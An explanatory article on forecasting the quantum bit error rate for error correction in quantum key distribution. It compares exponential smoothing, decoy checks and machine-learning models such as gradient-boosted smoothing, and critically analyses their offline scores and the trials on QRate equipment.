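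Liu, Wu and Huang (2020), in *Blind information reconciliation with variable step sizes for quantum key distribution*, tried to reduce the number of rounds by making each step larger than the last, because if decoding keeps failing, the error rate is probably high and Bob needs much more information. In their simulations with 64,800-bit codes, growing steps disclosed less information than large fixed steps at low error rates and took fewer rounds than small fixed steps at high error rates.

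### Smoothing over six earlier frames

The scheme that Borisov and colleagues published in 2022 takes its estimate from the frames it has already corrected. Once a frame has passed verification, the system knows exactly how many errors it contained. The estimate for frame i is an exponentially weighted average of the six frames before it. It starts with the oldest, EMA(i − 6) = E(i − 6), and then adds the others in turn:

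EMA(j) = 0.33 · E(j) + 0.67 · EMA(j − 1), for j from i − 5 to i − 1.

The team chose the weight of 0.33 by trial. It gives the latest frame 33% of the total weight and the four before it 22%, 15%, 10% and 7%. The oldest frame gets 14%, more than either of the two frames that came right after it, because the average starts from it.

The average follows gradual changes in the error rate and damps the effect of a single unusual frame, but it reacts slowly to a jump. It needs no sample, no additional message and hardly any computing.

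### From the estimate to a code

The system turns its estimate E into a desired code rate with the rule

R = 1 − 1.15 · h₂(E),

where 1.15 is the starting value for f_EC. It then chooses from its pool of nine codes and fine-tunes the result with punctured and shortened bits.

The pool covers estimates between about 1.1% and 9%. Below that range, the system uses the 0.9 code with as many punctured bits as the code allows. Above it, the system uses the 0.5 code with no punctured bits, which discloses 16,000 bits, or 59% of the sub-block.

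Suppose the error rate jumps suddenly from a steady 2% to 8%. The table shows how smoothing alone would respond, assuming the system corrects each frame and obtains that frame's true error rate. Correcting a sub-block at 8% requires disclosing at least 10,940 bits.

| Frames already corrected at 8% | Estimate | Desired code rate | Bits disclosed at first | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.84 | 4,420 | 6,520 |
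| 1 | 4.0% | 0.72 | 7,550 | 3,390 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 0.66 | 9,360 | 1,580 |
| 3 | 6.2% | 0.61 | 10,480 | 460 |
| 4 | 6.8% | 0.59 | 11,200 | none |
| 5 | 7.2% | 0.57 | 11,670 | none |
| 6 | 8.0% | 0.54 | 12,580 | none |

The first four frames after the jump start with too little information to be corrected. Extra rounds add too little to make up 6,520 bits in the time allowed, so the first frame would almost certainly fail.

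When the error rate drops back to 2%, the same delay makes the estimate too high. It is still 8% for the first frame and 6% for the second, so Alice discloses far more information than necessary.

### The penalty after a failure

When a frame fails verification, its error rate is unknown because Bob never found out which of his bits were wrong. The scheme therefore includes the frame in the average with an error rate of 0.5, the value for two unrelated strings. This gives up some efficiency to make the next frame more likely to succeed.

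On a link that had been steady at 2%, a single failure would raise the next three estimates to 17.8%, 12.6% and 9.1%. All three are above the range of the pool, so unless the decoy check described below intervenes, Alice would disclose 16,000 bits each time, about four times the minimum. Disclosing that much makes sense if the failure marks the start of a noisy stretch, but wastes a lot of key if it was an accident. Failures were rare in the team's tests, so the average loss of key was probably small.

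An earlier Russian system also assigned unverified blocks a 50% error rate when calculating its overall error rate. Kiktenko and colleagues note in their work on symmetric reconciliation that this produced an estimate of about 3.4% in a system that ran error correction at a QBER of about 1.9%.

### Detecting a jump from the decoys

Smoothing reflects a jump in the error rate only after the system has corrected a frame that contains it, but decoy pulses can reveal the jump earlier. They carry no key, so Alice can safely publish the bits she sent in them, and Bob can count their errors before he corrects anything. The system collects a whole block of key before it starts correcting errors, so by then it has a decoy error rate for each of the 50 sub-blocks.

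Borisov and colleagues compare each of these rates with their mean. If one differs from the mean by three standard deviations or more, the system uses the decoy error rate as its estimate for that sub-block instead of the smoothed value.

The decoy error rate is usually slightly higher than the signal error rate, because dark counts make up a larger share of detections when pulses are weaker. In the team's set-up, signal pulses contain 0.30 photons on average and the decoys used for the check contain 0.09. A simple calculation using the team's listed detector figures and a channel loss of 20 decibels gives an error rate of about 2.1% for signal pulses and 2.4% for these decoys. The team treats the decoy rate as an upper bound, which is safer than an underestimate because an underestimate can make a frame fail.

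In one example from QRate devices with a loss of 20 decibels, the error rate rose from 2% to as much as 8% somewhere between frames 200 and 250, and the estimate stayed close to the actual rate throughout.

However, the check can't detect small changes. These decoys are half as frequent as signal pulses and less than a third as strong, so a sub-block of 27,200 key bits comes with only about 4,100 decoy bits. Chance alone would typically move their error rate by 0.24 percentage points, so three standard deviations is at least 0.7 points even on a perfectly steady link. The check would normally miss a rise from 2% to 2.6%, although that would raise the minimum disclosure by about a fifth.

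Long bursts can also pass the check if the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the same 50 values, as the paper's description suggests. Suppose the decoy error rate jumps from 2% to 8% in three of the 50 sub-blocks. The mean is then 2.4% and the standard deviation 1.4 points, so the three high values lie almost four standard deviations above the mean. If ten sub-blocks are affected, the mean rises to 3.2% and the standard deviation to 2.4 points. The high values are then only two standard deviations above the mean, so the system has to rely on smoothing.

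### The test on QRate devices

Borisov's team first simulated links with average error rates from 0.5% to 10.5%, then ran their comparison on data from QRate devices, with losses equivalent to those of up to 100 kilometres of fibre. Besides the two blind schemes, they tested symmetric reconciliation, in which Alice and Bob both decode and, if that fails, exchange the bits whose values are least certain after decoding.

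| Scheme | Uses a prior estimate | Who decodes | Frame failures | Secret key from the 2022 scheme, by comparison | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 scheme | Yes | Bob | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | – | About twice that of the others |
| Symmetric | Yes | Both | Slightly more from 5 decibels up | Almost the same | About half |
| Blind, fixed steps | No | Bob | Up to 10% at 20 decibels | About 20% more | About half |
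| Blind, growing steps | No | Bob | Up to 10% at 20 decibels | About 40% more | About half |

Throughput here is the number of bits per second that error correction can process on a single processor. The symmetric scheme needed fewer extra rounds, but each decoding iteration took longer. Both schemes used the same prior estimate and code-choice method, so the forecast doesn't explain the symmetric scheme's lower throughput. The new scheme had higher throughput but didn't produce more key per second than the symmetric scheme, which suggests that error correction wasn't the slowest step in these tests.

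The blind schemes probably failed so often because both used the 0.8 code on these links. That code discloses at most 6,400 bits, which can't be enough for a frame with an error rate above about 3.9%. The 2022 scheme can switch to a lower-rate code.

Growing steps did worse than fixed ones here, although Liu and colleagues had found advantages for them. The team's version allowed only four extra rounds, which raised the total disclosure from 1,600 bits to 2,080, 3,040, 4,480 and 6,400. At a QBER of 2%, a frame that needs slightly more than 4,480 bits therefore discloses 6,400, for an f_EC of 1.66. With fixed steps it would disclose 4,960 bits, for an f_EC of 1.29. Smaller growing steps might have done better, so the 40% advantage depends partly on how the team set up the growing-step method.

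It is also unclear how well the results apply to longer links. Morozov, Elezov and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Error Correction Procedures to the Time-Bin Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*, point out that methods combining a rough prior estimate with several rounds of communication have shown gains only on messages of tens of thousands of bits. Systems on links of more than 100 kilometres can't always collect that much key at a time.

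### What smoothing still missed

On a steady link, the six-frame average is hard to improve on. At a true error probability of 2%, chance alone moves the QBER of a sub-block by about 0.085 percentage points. The six-frame average would typically miss by 0.094 points, about a tenth more, while the previous frame alone would miss by 0.12 points.

In their 2024 slides, Nigmatullin and colleagues describe the existing method as exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.33. They note that successive error rates are strongly correlated, which is why smoothing works, but that its mean squared error is high when the error rate is changing, as it does on unsteady links.

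Changing the weight would not solve this, because a larger weight would make the estimate follow jumps faster but also pass on more of the chance variation between frames. The scheme also uses the decoy error rates only when they cross the three-sigma threshold and never uses the gains, whereas the machine-learning models take both as regular inputs.

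## How do the machine-learning models forecast the error rate?

The team treats the forecast as a time-series problem, in which a model predicts the QBER of the next piece of key from the recent history of the link. In their slides, Nigmatullin and colleagues describe the state of the link at step t with six numbers, an error rate E and a gain Q for each of the three pulse intensities:

y_t = (E_μ, E_ν₁, E_ν₂, Q_μ, Q_ν₁, Q_ν₂).

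Here μ stands for the signal pulses, ν₁ for weak decoys and ν₂ for decoys that are almost empty. In the set-up that Borisov and colleagues used in 2022, these pulses contained 0.30, 0.09 and 0.003 photons on average. The model receives the latest six numbers and those of d earlier steps,

x_t = (y_t, y_{t−1}, …, y_{t−d}),

and returns the expected value of E_μ at step t + 1, given x_t. This is the average of what would follow if the same recent history occurred many times.

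The slides don't specify d. If d were 5, the model would use data from six frames, as the smoothing scheme does, and its input would be 36 numbers. The value may appear in the English version of the journal paper, which is about seven pages long and was published in Physics of Particles and Nuclei (2025). The freely available version is a two-page abstract.

An expected value is a sensible target on a steady link but less suitable when the error rate might jump. In an invented example, after a certain pattern the error rate stays at 2% nine times out of ten and jumps to 8% the tenth time. The expected value is 2.6%, and at that estimate the Moscow system would disclose about 5,440 bits of a sub-block, which is about 1,000 more than at an estimate of 2% but only half of what a frame at 8% requires. To do better, the model needs an input that differs between the two cases.

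### What the decoys add

Decoy pulses can provide such an input, because Alice and Bob can count the errors in them before they correct the key. The first author's code repository, *QBER Forecasting*, by rmnigm, describes a model that uses past values of the signal QBER and current values of other series. If those series include the decoy error rates of the frame about to be corrected, the model can respond to a jump in that frame.

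The slides define the inputs differently. Their x_t ends at step t, while the forecast is for step t + 1, so a jump would appear in the inputs one frame late. The decoys would still be useful, because they are a second measurement of the same link and help to distinguish a real change from random variation. They are also available when a frame has failed and its signal QBER is unknown.

The repository also mentions seven series but lists only six. MIEM HSE's project page includes a theoretical model among the planned inputs, so the seventh could be that model's prediction. NUST MISIS announced that the decoy figures reveal sudden changes. This fits the repository's description better than the slides', but it doesn't establish which version ran on the equipment.

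Changes in the fibre or the detectors show up in the decoys because all the pulses take the same path and differ only in brightness. In the standard model of such a link, a pulse with an average of μ photons has

Q = Y₀ + 1 − e^(−ημ) and E · Q = ½ · Y₀ + e_opt · (1 − e^(−ημ)),

where Y₀ is the probability of a dark count, η the probability that a photon survives the fibre and registers in a detector, and e_opt the share of photons that reach the wrong detector because of misaligned optics. The second formula counts half of the dark counts as errors. The table applies both formulas to the 2022 set-up at a channel loss of 20 decibels, first under normal conditions and then with one thing changed at a time.

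| Situation | Signal error rate | Weak-decoy error rate | Error rate of near-empty decoys | Signal detections per 10,000 pulses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.1% | 2.4% | 12% | 3.9 |
| Optical error rises from 2% to 6% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 15% | 3.9 |
| Fibre transmits half as much light | 2.2% | 2.8% | 18% | 2.0 |
| Ten times as many dark counts | 3.2% | 5.8% | 37% | 4.0 |

Each fault affects the gain and error rates differently. Misalignment raises the signal and weak-decoy error rates by the same amount and does not change the gain. A loss of light halves the gain but barely affects the signal error rate. Extra dark counts affect the dimmer pulses most.

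The last row also shows a weakness of the 2022 scheme. Once its three-sigma check detects a jump, it uses the weak-decoy error rate as its estimate for the signal. With ten times as many dark counts, the estimate would be 5.8% when the signal QBER was 3.2%, and Alice would disclose over 50% more than with a correct estimate. A model trained on similar episodes could learn that the signal error rate rises less than the decoy error rate when the near-empty decoys also get much worse.

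However, the decoy figures are noisy. By the same formulas, a sub-block with 27,200 key bits has only about 170 bits from near-empty decoys, and chance alone would typically move their error rate by 2.5 percentage points. The signal gain is much steadier because it is based on tens of thousands of detections per sub-block. Training has to determine how much weight to give each input.

### The models compared

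Nigmatullin and colleagues compared seven established types of model and the hybrid described in the next part. Exponential smoothing, the existing method, uses only the past signal QBER, so decoy data do not affect its forecast.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a standard statistical method that forecasts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and its own recent forecasting errors. If the series drifts, ARIMA can work with the changes between successive values. Exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA, but ARIMA has more weights and fits them to the data. Ordinary ARIMA uses only the series it is forecasting. Some versions also accept other series as inputs, but the slides don't show whether the team added the decoy series this way.

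In its simplest form, kernel regression compares the recent history with every stretch of the training data and averages what followed each one, giving the closest matches the most weight. It can therefore follow curved relationships that a weighted sum would miss. It becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows, because two stretches rarely match in all of them.

The other types include three neural networks. The simplest kind is a multilayer perceptron, which passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts the weights. The network receives the whole history as one list of numbers, so it has to learn from the data which entries are the most recent.

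An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the history one step at a time and maintains an internal memory. At each step, learned "gates" control how much of that memory to keep and how much new information to add. This suits series in which an earlier event, such as a recalibration, affects values many steps later.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, compares all the time steps in its input with each other and learns which ones matter for the forecast. It can relate distant steps directly, but it usually needs a lot of training data because it has few built-in assumptions about time series.

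Gradient boosting uses decision trees. A tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether the latest weak-decoy error rate is above 3%, and returns a number that depends on the results. One small tree makes a poor forecast, so boosting starts from a simple estimate, usually the average of the training data, and adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors.

The repository's required software matches this selection. Ecosyste.ms' *rmnigm / qber-forecasting*, an automatic listing, includes statsmodels for statistical forecasting, scikit-learn for general machine learning, PyTorch for neural networks and CatBoost for gradient boosting. The slides don't give the sizes of the networks or how the team tuned them. These details matter for the comparison, since a transformer can do badly simply because it is too large for the data or poorly tuned.

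### Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing

The model that did best on the recorded data combines smoothing with boosted trees. Smoothing follows the general level of the error rate well but reacts slowly to jumps and ignores most of the decoy data. Trees can combine all the inputs, but their forecasts are averages of training examples. If the training data contained almost no frames above 8%, ordinary boosted trees could hardly forecast 10%, even after several frames in a row at that level.

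The team therefore replaced the usual starting guess with a smoothing forecast. The slides give the result as

ŷ = f_AR(x) + α · f_GB(x),

where f_AR is the smoothing forecast, f_GB the sum of the trees and α a scaling factor. Training chooses the trees so as to minimise

Σ_i [y_i − f_AR(x_i) − f_GB(x_i)]²,

where y_i is the actual QBER of training frame i. The procedure has four steps:

1. The smoothing method forecasts every frame in the training data.
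2. Subtracting these forecasts from the actual error rates leaves the residuals, which are positive where smoothing guessed too low.
3. The first tree looks for questions that sort the frames into groups with similar residuals. For each group, it returns the average residual.
4. The next tree does the same with whatever error remains, and so on until further trees stop helping.

The model computes the smoothing forecast, runs the inputs through all the trees and adds their scaled total to that forecast. Because the smoothing forecast already contains the current level of the error rate, the trees have to learn only the deviations from it. Forecasters who use ordinary trees often convert a series into changes first, so that its level doesn't matter. The remark in the slides that the method needs no additional transformations may mean that it can skip this step.

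The following example is invented, and its three trees ask only one question each. Suppose that the link has been steady at a QBER of 2.0% and that the latest frame had 3.0%. With a weight of 0.33 on the latest value, smoothing forecasts 2.33%. The trees then respond as follows:

| Question | Answer | Tree's output, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Is the latest weak-decoy error rate above 3.5%? | Yes, it is 4.8% | +0.9 |
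| Is the latest signal QBER above 2.8%? | Yes, it is 3.0% | +0.5 |
| Have signal detections fallen below 3 per 10,000 pulses? | No, there are 3.9 | +0.1 |

The outputs add up to 1.5 points. If α is 0.8, the correction is 1.2 points and the final forecast is 3.53%. Suppose the frame's actual QBER is 3.7%, which requires at least 6,210 disclosed bits. With the smoothing forecast alone, Alice would disclose about 4,990, too few for Bob to correct the frame. With the corrected forecast, she would disclose about 6,890, 11% more than the minimum. On a steady link, the trees would return values close to zero, so the forecast would stay close to that of plain smoothing.

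The slides don't give the number of trees, the number of questions in each, or the value of α in this formula, which scales the trees' correction. A value below 1 makes the correction smaller than the one the trees learned. The slides also use α for the baseline's smoothing weight of 0.33, but that is a different quantity. The label f_AR suggests an autoregressive forecast, a weighted sum of past values with fitted weights, although the slides describe the first component as exponential smoothing. The paper's abstract mentions both "gradient boosting with autoregressive components" and "exponential smoothing hybrids", so the team may have tried more than one starting forecast.

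The squared-error loss doesn't fully match the purpose of the forecast. It penalizes a miss of 0.1 percentage points equally at every error rate, but such a miss changes the number of disclosed bits by about 175 at a QBER of 2% and by about 110 at 8%. It also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although an overestimate wastes key and an underestimate can make decoding fail. The team compared methods mainly by the correction efficiency f_EC, so the model with the smallest forecasting error isn't necessarily the best one for the equipment.

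### Why a light model helps

Nigmatullin and colleagues call gradient-boosted exponential smoothing "lightweight and interpretable" in the English abstract of their paper. The Russian abstract refers to computationally light classical algorithms but doesn't mention interpretability.

"Lightweight" means that a forecast takes little computation. With CatBoost's default settings of 1,000 trees and up to six comparisons per tree, one forecast would take about 6,000 comparisons and 1,000 additions. An ordinary processor can do this in a small fraction of a millisecond. The team may have used other settings.

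Forecasting speed matters because the latest signal QBER becomes available only once the system has verified the previous frame. If the system corrects frames one after another, slow forecasting delays every frame. Borisov and colleagues derive the limit of a few milliseconds per frame mainly from the time messages take on the ordinary channel, and partly from the available hardware and the rate at which sifted key arrives.

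A small neural network could probably meet this limit too, so the stronger reason for using a light model is that it leaves the processor free for decoding. Decoding takes far more work than forecasting because the decoder updates its values for 32,000 bits in every iteration. A light model also needs no graphics processor and takes little time to retrain. In the team's experiments on real transmitters, the model ran as a separate program that the key-processing software called through Apache Thrift, a framework for connecting programs written in different languages. Each call adds a small delay.

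"Interpretable" means that an engineer can trace how the inputs produced a forecast. If the model forecasts 3.53% and the frame's actual error rate is 2%, the engineer can see how much of the forecast's error came from smoothing and how much from the trees, and then find the questions that led to the correction. An LSTM's forecasts can't be traced this way because its memory is a set of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sum of a thousand trees is also hard to read, so in practice engineers would use summary figures that show how much each input contributes to the forecasts. The slides contain no such figures, so they don't show whether the gains, for example, made any difference.

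### Retraining during operation

A trained model can forecast poorly when a link behaves differently from those in its training data. Devices differ, fibres age, and a detector can develop a fault that never occurred while the team was collecting data. According to the slides, the fixed model, trained on the whole dataset, became less precise on unfamiliar data of this kind, partly because steady stretches dominated the data. If nearly all the training frames come from a steady link, the trees have few jumps from which to learn how large a correction to make.

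The hybrid design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Smoothing adapts to any new level within a few frames, but the trees keep applying corrections they learned elsewhere. If a new device's weak-decoy error rate is normally 3.6%, the first tree in the invented example would add 0.72 points to every forecast (its output of 0.9 multiplied by an α of 0.8).

The team therefore retrained the model periodically while the system was running. QKD equipment suits this because it produces its own training examples. The system can store the QBER of each verified frame with the inputs that preceded it. One block of key supplies up to 50 examples, and the parties don't have to reveal any extra bits to get them. At each retraining, the system replaces the old trees with new ones fitted to the stored examples.

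A model trained only on the last few blocks adapts quickly to a new device, but those blocks may not include any jumps in the QBER. A longer history contains more jumps, but also more frames from conditions that no longer apply. Failed frames can't serve as examples because their QBER is unknown. Failures are most likely just after the QBER rises suddenly, so the stored examples may lack some of the most useful frames.

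The slides don't specify how often the team retrained the model, how much data it used each time, or how it handled failed frames. They describe the retrained model only as gradient boosting on regression trees, so it is unclear whether the model still started from a smoothing forecast.

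## How accurate were the forecasts, and did error correction improve?

The best model's typical forecasting error on recorded data was a fifth smaller than that of exponential smoothing. Error correction improved slightly in one trial on working equipment and practically not at all in another. These results come from a 15-minute talk that Nigmatullin and colleagues gave on 22 October 2024.

### Accuracy on recorded data

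The team scored each model on test datasets with four measures, which all compare the forecast QBER of a frame with the actual one:

- **Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average size of the miss, whether the forecast was too high or too low.
- **Root-mean-square error (RMSE)** squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses count for more.
- **Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE)** expresses each miss as a percentage of the frame's actual QBER before averaging.
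- **R²** is one minus the mean squared miss divided by the variance of the actual QBER. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that always gives the average scores 0.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose four frames have error rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 6%, and a model's forecasts are off by 0.1 percentage points for each of the first three and by 3 points for the last. The MAE is 0.83 points, the RMSE 1.50 points, the MAPE 16% and R² 0.25. The forecasts are good for three of the frames, but the RMSE and R² depend almost entirely on the fourth.

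The table gives the scores from the talk, with RMSE and MAE in percentage points of QBER. The last column is calculated from the RMSE and R².

| Model | R² | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | Implied spread of the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.429 | 0.543 | 0.336 | 13.2% | 0.718 |
| ARIMA | 0.560 | 0.477 | 0.279 | 10.9% | 0.719 |
| Kernel regression | 0.587 | 0.462 | 0.268 | 10.3% | 0.719 |
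| Multilayer perceptron | 0.588 | 0.461 | 0.267 | 10.1% | 0.718 |
| LSTM | 0.618 | 0.452 | 0.277 | 10.8% | 0.732 |
| Transformer | 0.385 | 0.520 | 0.303 | 11.8% | 0.663 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.626 | 0.435 | 0.252 | 9.7% | 0.711 |
| Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing | 0.628 | 0.434 | 0.245 | 9.5% | 0.712 |

Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing scored best on all four measures. Its RMSE was 20% lower than that of plain smoothing (0.00434 versus 0.00543, with the QBER written as a fraction), and its MAE was 27% lower.

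The hybrid model barely beat ordinary gradient boosting, at 0.00434 against 0.00435, and the MAE differed by about 3%. Starting from a smoothing forecast therefore added little on these data, and the trees must account for most of the improvement. Nigmatullin and colleagues give neither the number of test frames nor a margin of error, so differences this small could be due to chance. The hybrid design might still help on a link whose error rate moves outside the range of the training data, where ordinary trees do badly, but these averages can't show whether it does.

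ARIMA achieved about 60% of the best model's reduction in RMSE. If the team used ordinary ARIMA, without decoy data, most of the best model's improvement came from making better use of the same past error rates, and the rest came from decoy data and more flexible models.

The 2022 scheme uses a decoy check alongside smoothing, but the talk doesn't mention this check. If the offline baseline left it out, the comparison overstates how much the new models improve on the existing system, especially during jumps.

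### How large the remaining misses are

Dividing the MAE by the MAPE gives a rough estimate of the error rates in the test data, between 2.5% and 2.7% for all eight models. This is close to the highest average that Borisov and colleagues measured on QRate links in 2022. At a QBER of 2.5%, chance alone would typically shift the error rate of a 27,200-bit sub-block by about 0.095 percentage points. If the recorded frames were that size, the best model's RMSE of 0.434 points was more than four times what chance would cause.

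Most of that excess probably comes from a few large misses. When errors follow a bell curve, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE. Here it is 1.62 times the MAE for smoothing and 1.77 times for the best model. The higher ratio means the best model reduced the MAE by a larger proportion than the RMSE, which suggests it helped more with ordinary frames than with the worst ones.

MIEM HSE lists catching abrupt jumps among the project's goals, but the four measures average over steady and unsteady periods, so they don't show how well any model did this. Separate scores for the frames around each jump would show it.

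### Were the models tested on the same frames?

The transformer has a lower RMSE than exponential smoothing but also a lower R². On the same test frames, the model with the lower RMSE must also have the higher R², because both metrics depend on the mean squared error.

The last column of the table shows why. The definition of R² can be rearranged to give the standard deviation of the actual error rates:

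spread = RMSE / √(1 − R²).

This should be the same for every model, but it is about 0.72 points for the first four, 0.73 for the LSTM and only 0.66 for the transformer. The two boosted models have a value of 0.71, a small difference but more than rounding can explain.

The team may have scored some models on slightly different sets of frames. A network that needs a long history, for instance, can't forecast the first frames of a recording. The scores may instead be averages over several datasets, in which case the formula holds only approximately. But the first four models agree so closely that different test frames seem more likely.

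Differences in how much the data varied affect the comparison with neural networks. The transformer's frames apparently varied less, which made a low RMSE easier to achieve, and by R² it did worse than plain smoothing. The LSTM's frames varied more. If it had kept its R² of 0.618 on data with the same spread as that used for gradient-boosted smoothing, the best model, its RMSE would have been about 0.440 points instead of 0.452. Gradient-boosted smoothing would then have led it by a little over 1% instead of 4%. On MAE, the multilayer perceptron came closer than the LSTM, but gradient-boosted smoothing still beat it by 8%.

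Boosting's lead over smoothing is much more certain than its lead over the best neural networks, because the 20% difference in RMSE between boosting and smoothing is far larger than the 1% difference in the spread of the data. Even if boosting only matched the neural networks, it would still be the better choice for this equipment because it is a lighter model.

### Two trials on real transmitters

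The forecasts are meant to improve error correction, but offline scores measure only their accuracy. The team therefore ran two trials on real transmitters and compared the correction efficiency, f_EC, with its value under exponential smoothing.

| Model on the equipment | f_EC with smoothing | f_EC with machine learning | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing, trained once on the whole dataset | 1.368 | 1.349 | 0.019 | about 0.000001 |
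| Gradient boosting, retrained periodically during operation | 1.230 | 1.229 | 0.001 | about 0.257 |

Lower values are better. Nigmatullin and colleagues call the improvement with the fixed model significant and report no significant improvement with the retrained one.

The p-values come from a test of whether two averages are equal. If the forecasting method made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur in about one in a million trials for the fixed model and about one in four for the retrained model.

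A p-value depends on the number of frames and how much f_EC varies between them, as well as on the size of the improvement, so a low p-value doesn't show that the improvement is large. If f_EC typically varied by 0.1 from frame to frame, a difference of 0.019 would give a p-value of one in a million with about 1,300 frames per method. A difference of 0.001 would have 19 times less practical value, but it would give the same p-value with about 480,000 frames per method.

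The p-values can be used to estimate a margin of error. Assuming an ordinary two-sided test and 95% confidence, the gain with the fixed model was between roughly 0.011 and 0.027. The gain with the retrained model was less than 0.006, even allowing for rounding in the published figures. The trial of the retrained model was therefore long enough that it would almost certainly have detected a gain as large as the fixed model's.

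These margins are valid only if the frames are independent, which is doubtful because successive error rates are strongly correlated and f_EC values probably are too. If the f_EC values of neighbouring frames had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each further frame, the trial would contain only about a third as much information as the same number of independent frames. The p-value for the fixed model would then rise from one in a million to about 0.005. At a correlation of 0.8 it would be about 0.1, which is not usually considered significant.

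The talk also doesn't describe how the team divided the frames between the two methods, which matters for interpreting the result. If smoothing ran on one day and the machine-learning model on another, a slight change in the link could by itself produce a difference of 0.019, and the p-value would not reveal this. Alternating between the methods every few frames would expose both to the same conditions.

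### Why the trials can't be compared with each other

The retrained model's better f_EC, 1.229 against 1.349 for the fixed model, doesn't show that retraining helped, because plain smoothing also improved between the trials, from 1.368 to 1.230. That change of 0.138 is about seven times the fixed model's gain over smoothing, so something other than the forecasting model must have differed between the trials.

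A difference in average error rate may explain why f_EC differed between the two trials. In the 2022 simulations by Borisov and colleagues, f_EC was higher at low error rates and varied more between frames. The stability of the link may also have played a part, since sudden changes lead to both overestimates and extra rounds. Nigmatullin and colleagues put the usual f_EC at around 1.2 to 1.3. Both values from the trial of the fixed model are above that range and both from the other trial are within it, which suggests that the fixed model ran under less favourable conditions.

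The team also switched from a fixed model to a retrained one and, judging by the description, from gradient-boosted smoothing to ordinary gradient boosting. The lack of improvement could therefore be due to the retraining, the different model or the conditions on the link. To separate these causes, the team would have to run the fixed model, the retrained model and smoothing in turn on the same link.

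### What the improvement is worth

The talk doesn't give the average QBER for either trial. The next table uses an assumed QBER of 2%, at which correcting a 27,200-bit sub-block requires disclosing at least 3,847 bits.

| | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits disclosed with smoothing | 5,263 | 4,732 |
| Bits disclosed with machine learning | 5,190 | 4,728 |
| Saving per sub-block | 73 | 4 |
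| Saving as a share of the disclosure | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Saving per block of 1.36 million bits | about 3,650 | about 190 |

Every bit saved this way stays in the final key. The fixed model would add enough key per block for 14 encryption keys of 256 bits each, while the retrained model would add too little for one.

The relative gain in secret key depends on the link. In the earlier example, with a single-photon share of 0.6 and a single-photon error rate of at most 3%, the fixed model would raise the yield by 0.9%, from about 394,200 to 397,900 bits per block, and the retrained model would raise it by about 0.05%. The 2022 scheme's advantage over blind correction was at least 20 times as large.

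Reducing f_EC by 0.019 saves more bits at higher error rates, about 42 per sub-block at a QBER of 1% and about 100 at 3%.

This calculation assumes that the share of failed frames stays the same. A forecasting method that tends to underestimate the error rate can reduce the average disclosure while causing more frames to fail, and the average f_EC may exclude failed frames. In the example, the 0.9% gain would disappear if the failure rate rose by 0.9 percentage points. A rise that large seems unlikely, since failures were below 0.1% in the 2022 tests, but the team reported no failure rates for the trials.

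Nigmatullin and colleagues also conclude that their forecasts speed up error correction, but the evidence is indirect. A lower f_EC can mean that Alice and Bob needed fewer extra rounds, but f_EC also falls when Alice overestimates the error rate less often, which saves no rounds. The talk contains no figures for decoding time, throughput or number of rounds.

### Why better forecasts changed so little

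The average forecasting error fell by 27%, but the number of disclosed bits fell by only 1.4%, mainly because the forecast determines a small part of the disclosure. Even if Alice knew the error rate perfectly, she would have to send the theoretical minimum plus the margin that the decoder needs.

The improvement measured on the equipment agrees fairly well with a rough estimate from the offline scores. At a QBER of 2.5%, an overestimate of 0.336 percentage points, the average forecast error of smoothing, makes Alice disclose about 545 bits more than a correct estimate would. With an overestimate of 0.245 points, the best model's average error, she discloses about 400 bits more. The difference of 145 bits lowers f_EC by 0.03. If about half of the forecasts are too high, and low forecasts add rounds but few disclosed bits, the average reduction is around 0.016, close to the 0.019 that the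 team measured with the fixed model.

Borisov and colleagues treat the starting value of 1.15 as the lowest f_EC their scheme can reach, however good the forecast, because extra rounds only disclose more information. (A single frame can have a lower value if its error rate was underestimated and Bob still decodes it.) If the trials also started at 1.15, f_EC with smoothing was 0.218 above this limit in the trial of the fixed model, and the new forecast reduced that gap by about 9%. In the trial of the retrained model, the gap was only 0.080, and the forecast reduced it by about 1%. Better forecasts could not remove the whole gap in either trial, because some frames need extra rounds even when the estimate is right.

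### The team's explanation

Nigmatullin and colleagues attribute weaker performance under some conditions to poor generalisation and to data dominated by stable periods. Both reasons are plausible for the fixed model, but they don't fully explain the result with the retrained model, which was supposed to adapt. Retraining may have worsened the shortage of jumps in the training data, so that the model learned to produce roughly the same forecasts as smoothing.

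There may also have been little room for improvement. On a steady link, the error of the six-frame average is only about a tenth larger than the unavoidable random error. By a similar estimate to the earlier one, removing that excess at a QBER of 2% would save only about six bits per sub-block. If the link was steady during the trial, a saving of four bits would be close to the most any forecast could achieve.

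If the retrained model failed to learn about jumps, more varied training data could help. If the link was steady, the trial shows that the model does no harm under easy conditions but doesn't test it under the difficult ones it was designed for. Plotting the QBER during the trial, or reporting f_EC separately for steady and unsteady periods, would show which explanation applies.

### "Significant improvements"

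The abstract of the 2025 journal paper is more positive than the talk. In it, Nigmatullin and colleagues report "significant improvements in error correction efficiency" over traditional methods, particularly when the calibration drifts or the signal's behaviour changes over time. They give no figures there and don't mention any trial that produced no significant gain.

*Review of Particles & Nuclei, #6 (Vol. 56) 2025* (2025), from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), which publishes the journal, shows that the paper belongs to the proceedings of the conference where the team gave its talk. The abstract may therefore refer to the same trials, but the paper was published more than a year after the talk, so the team could have added others.

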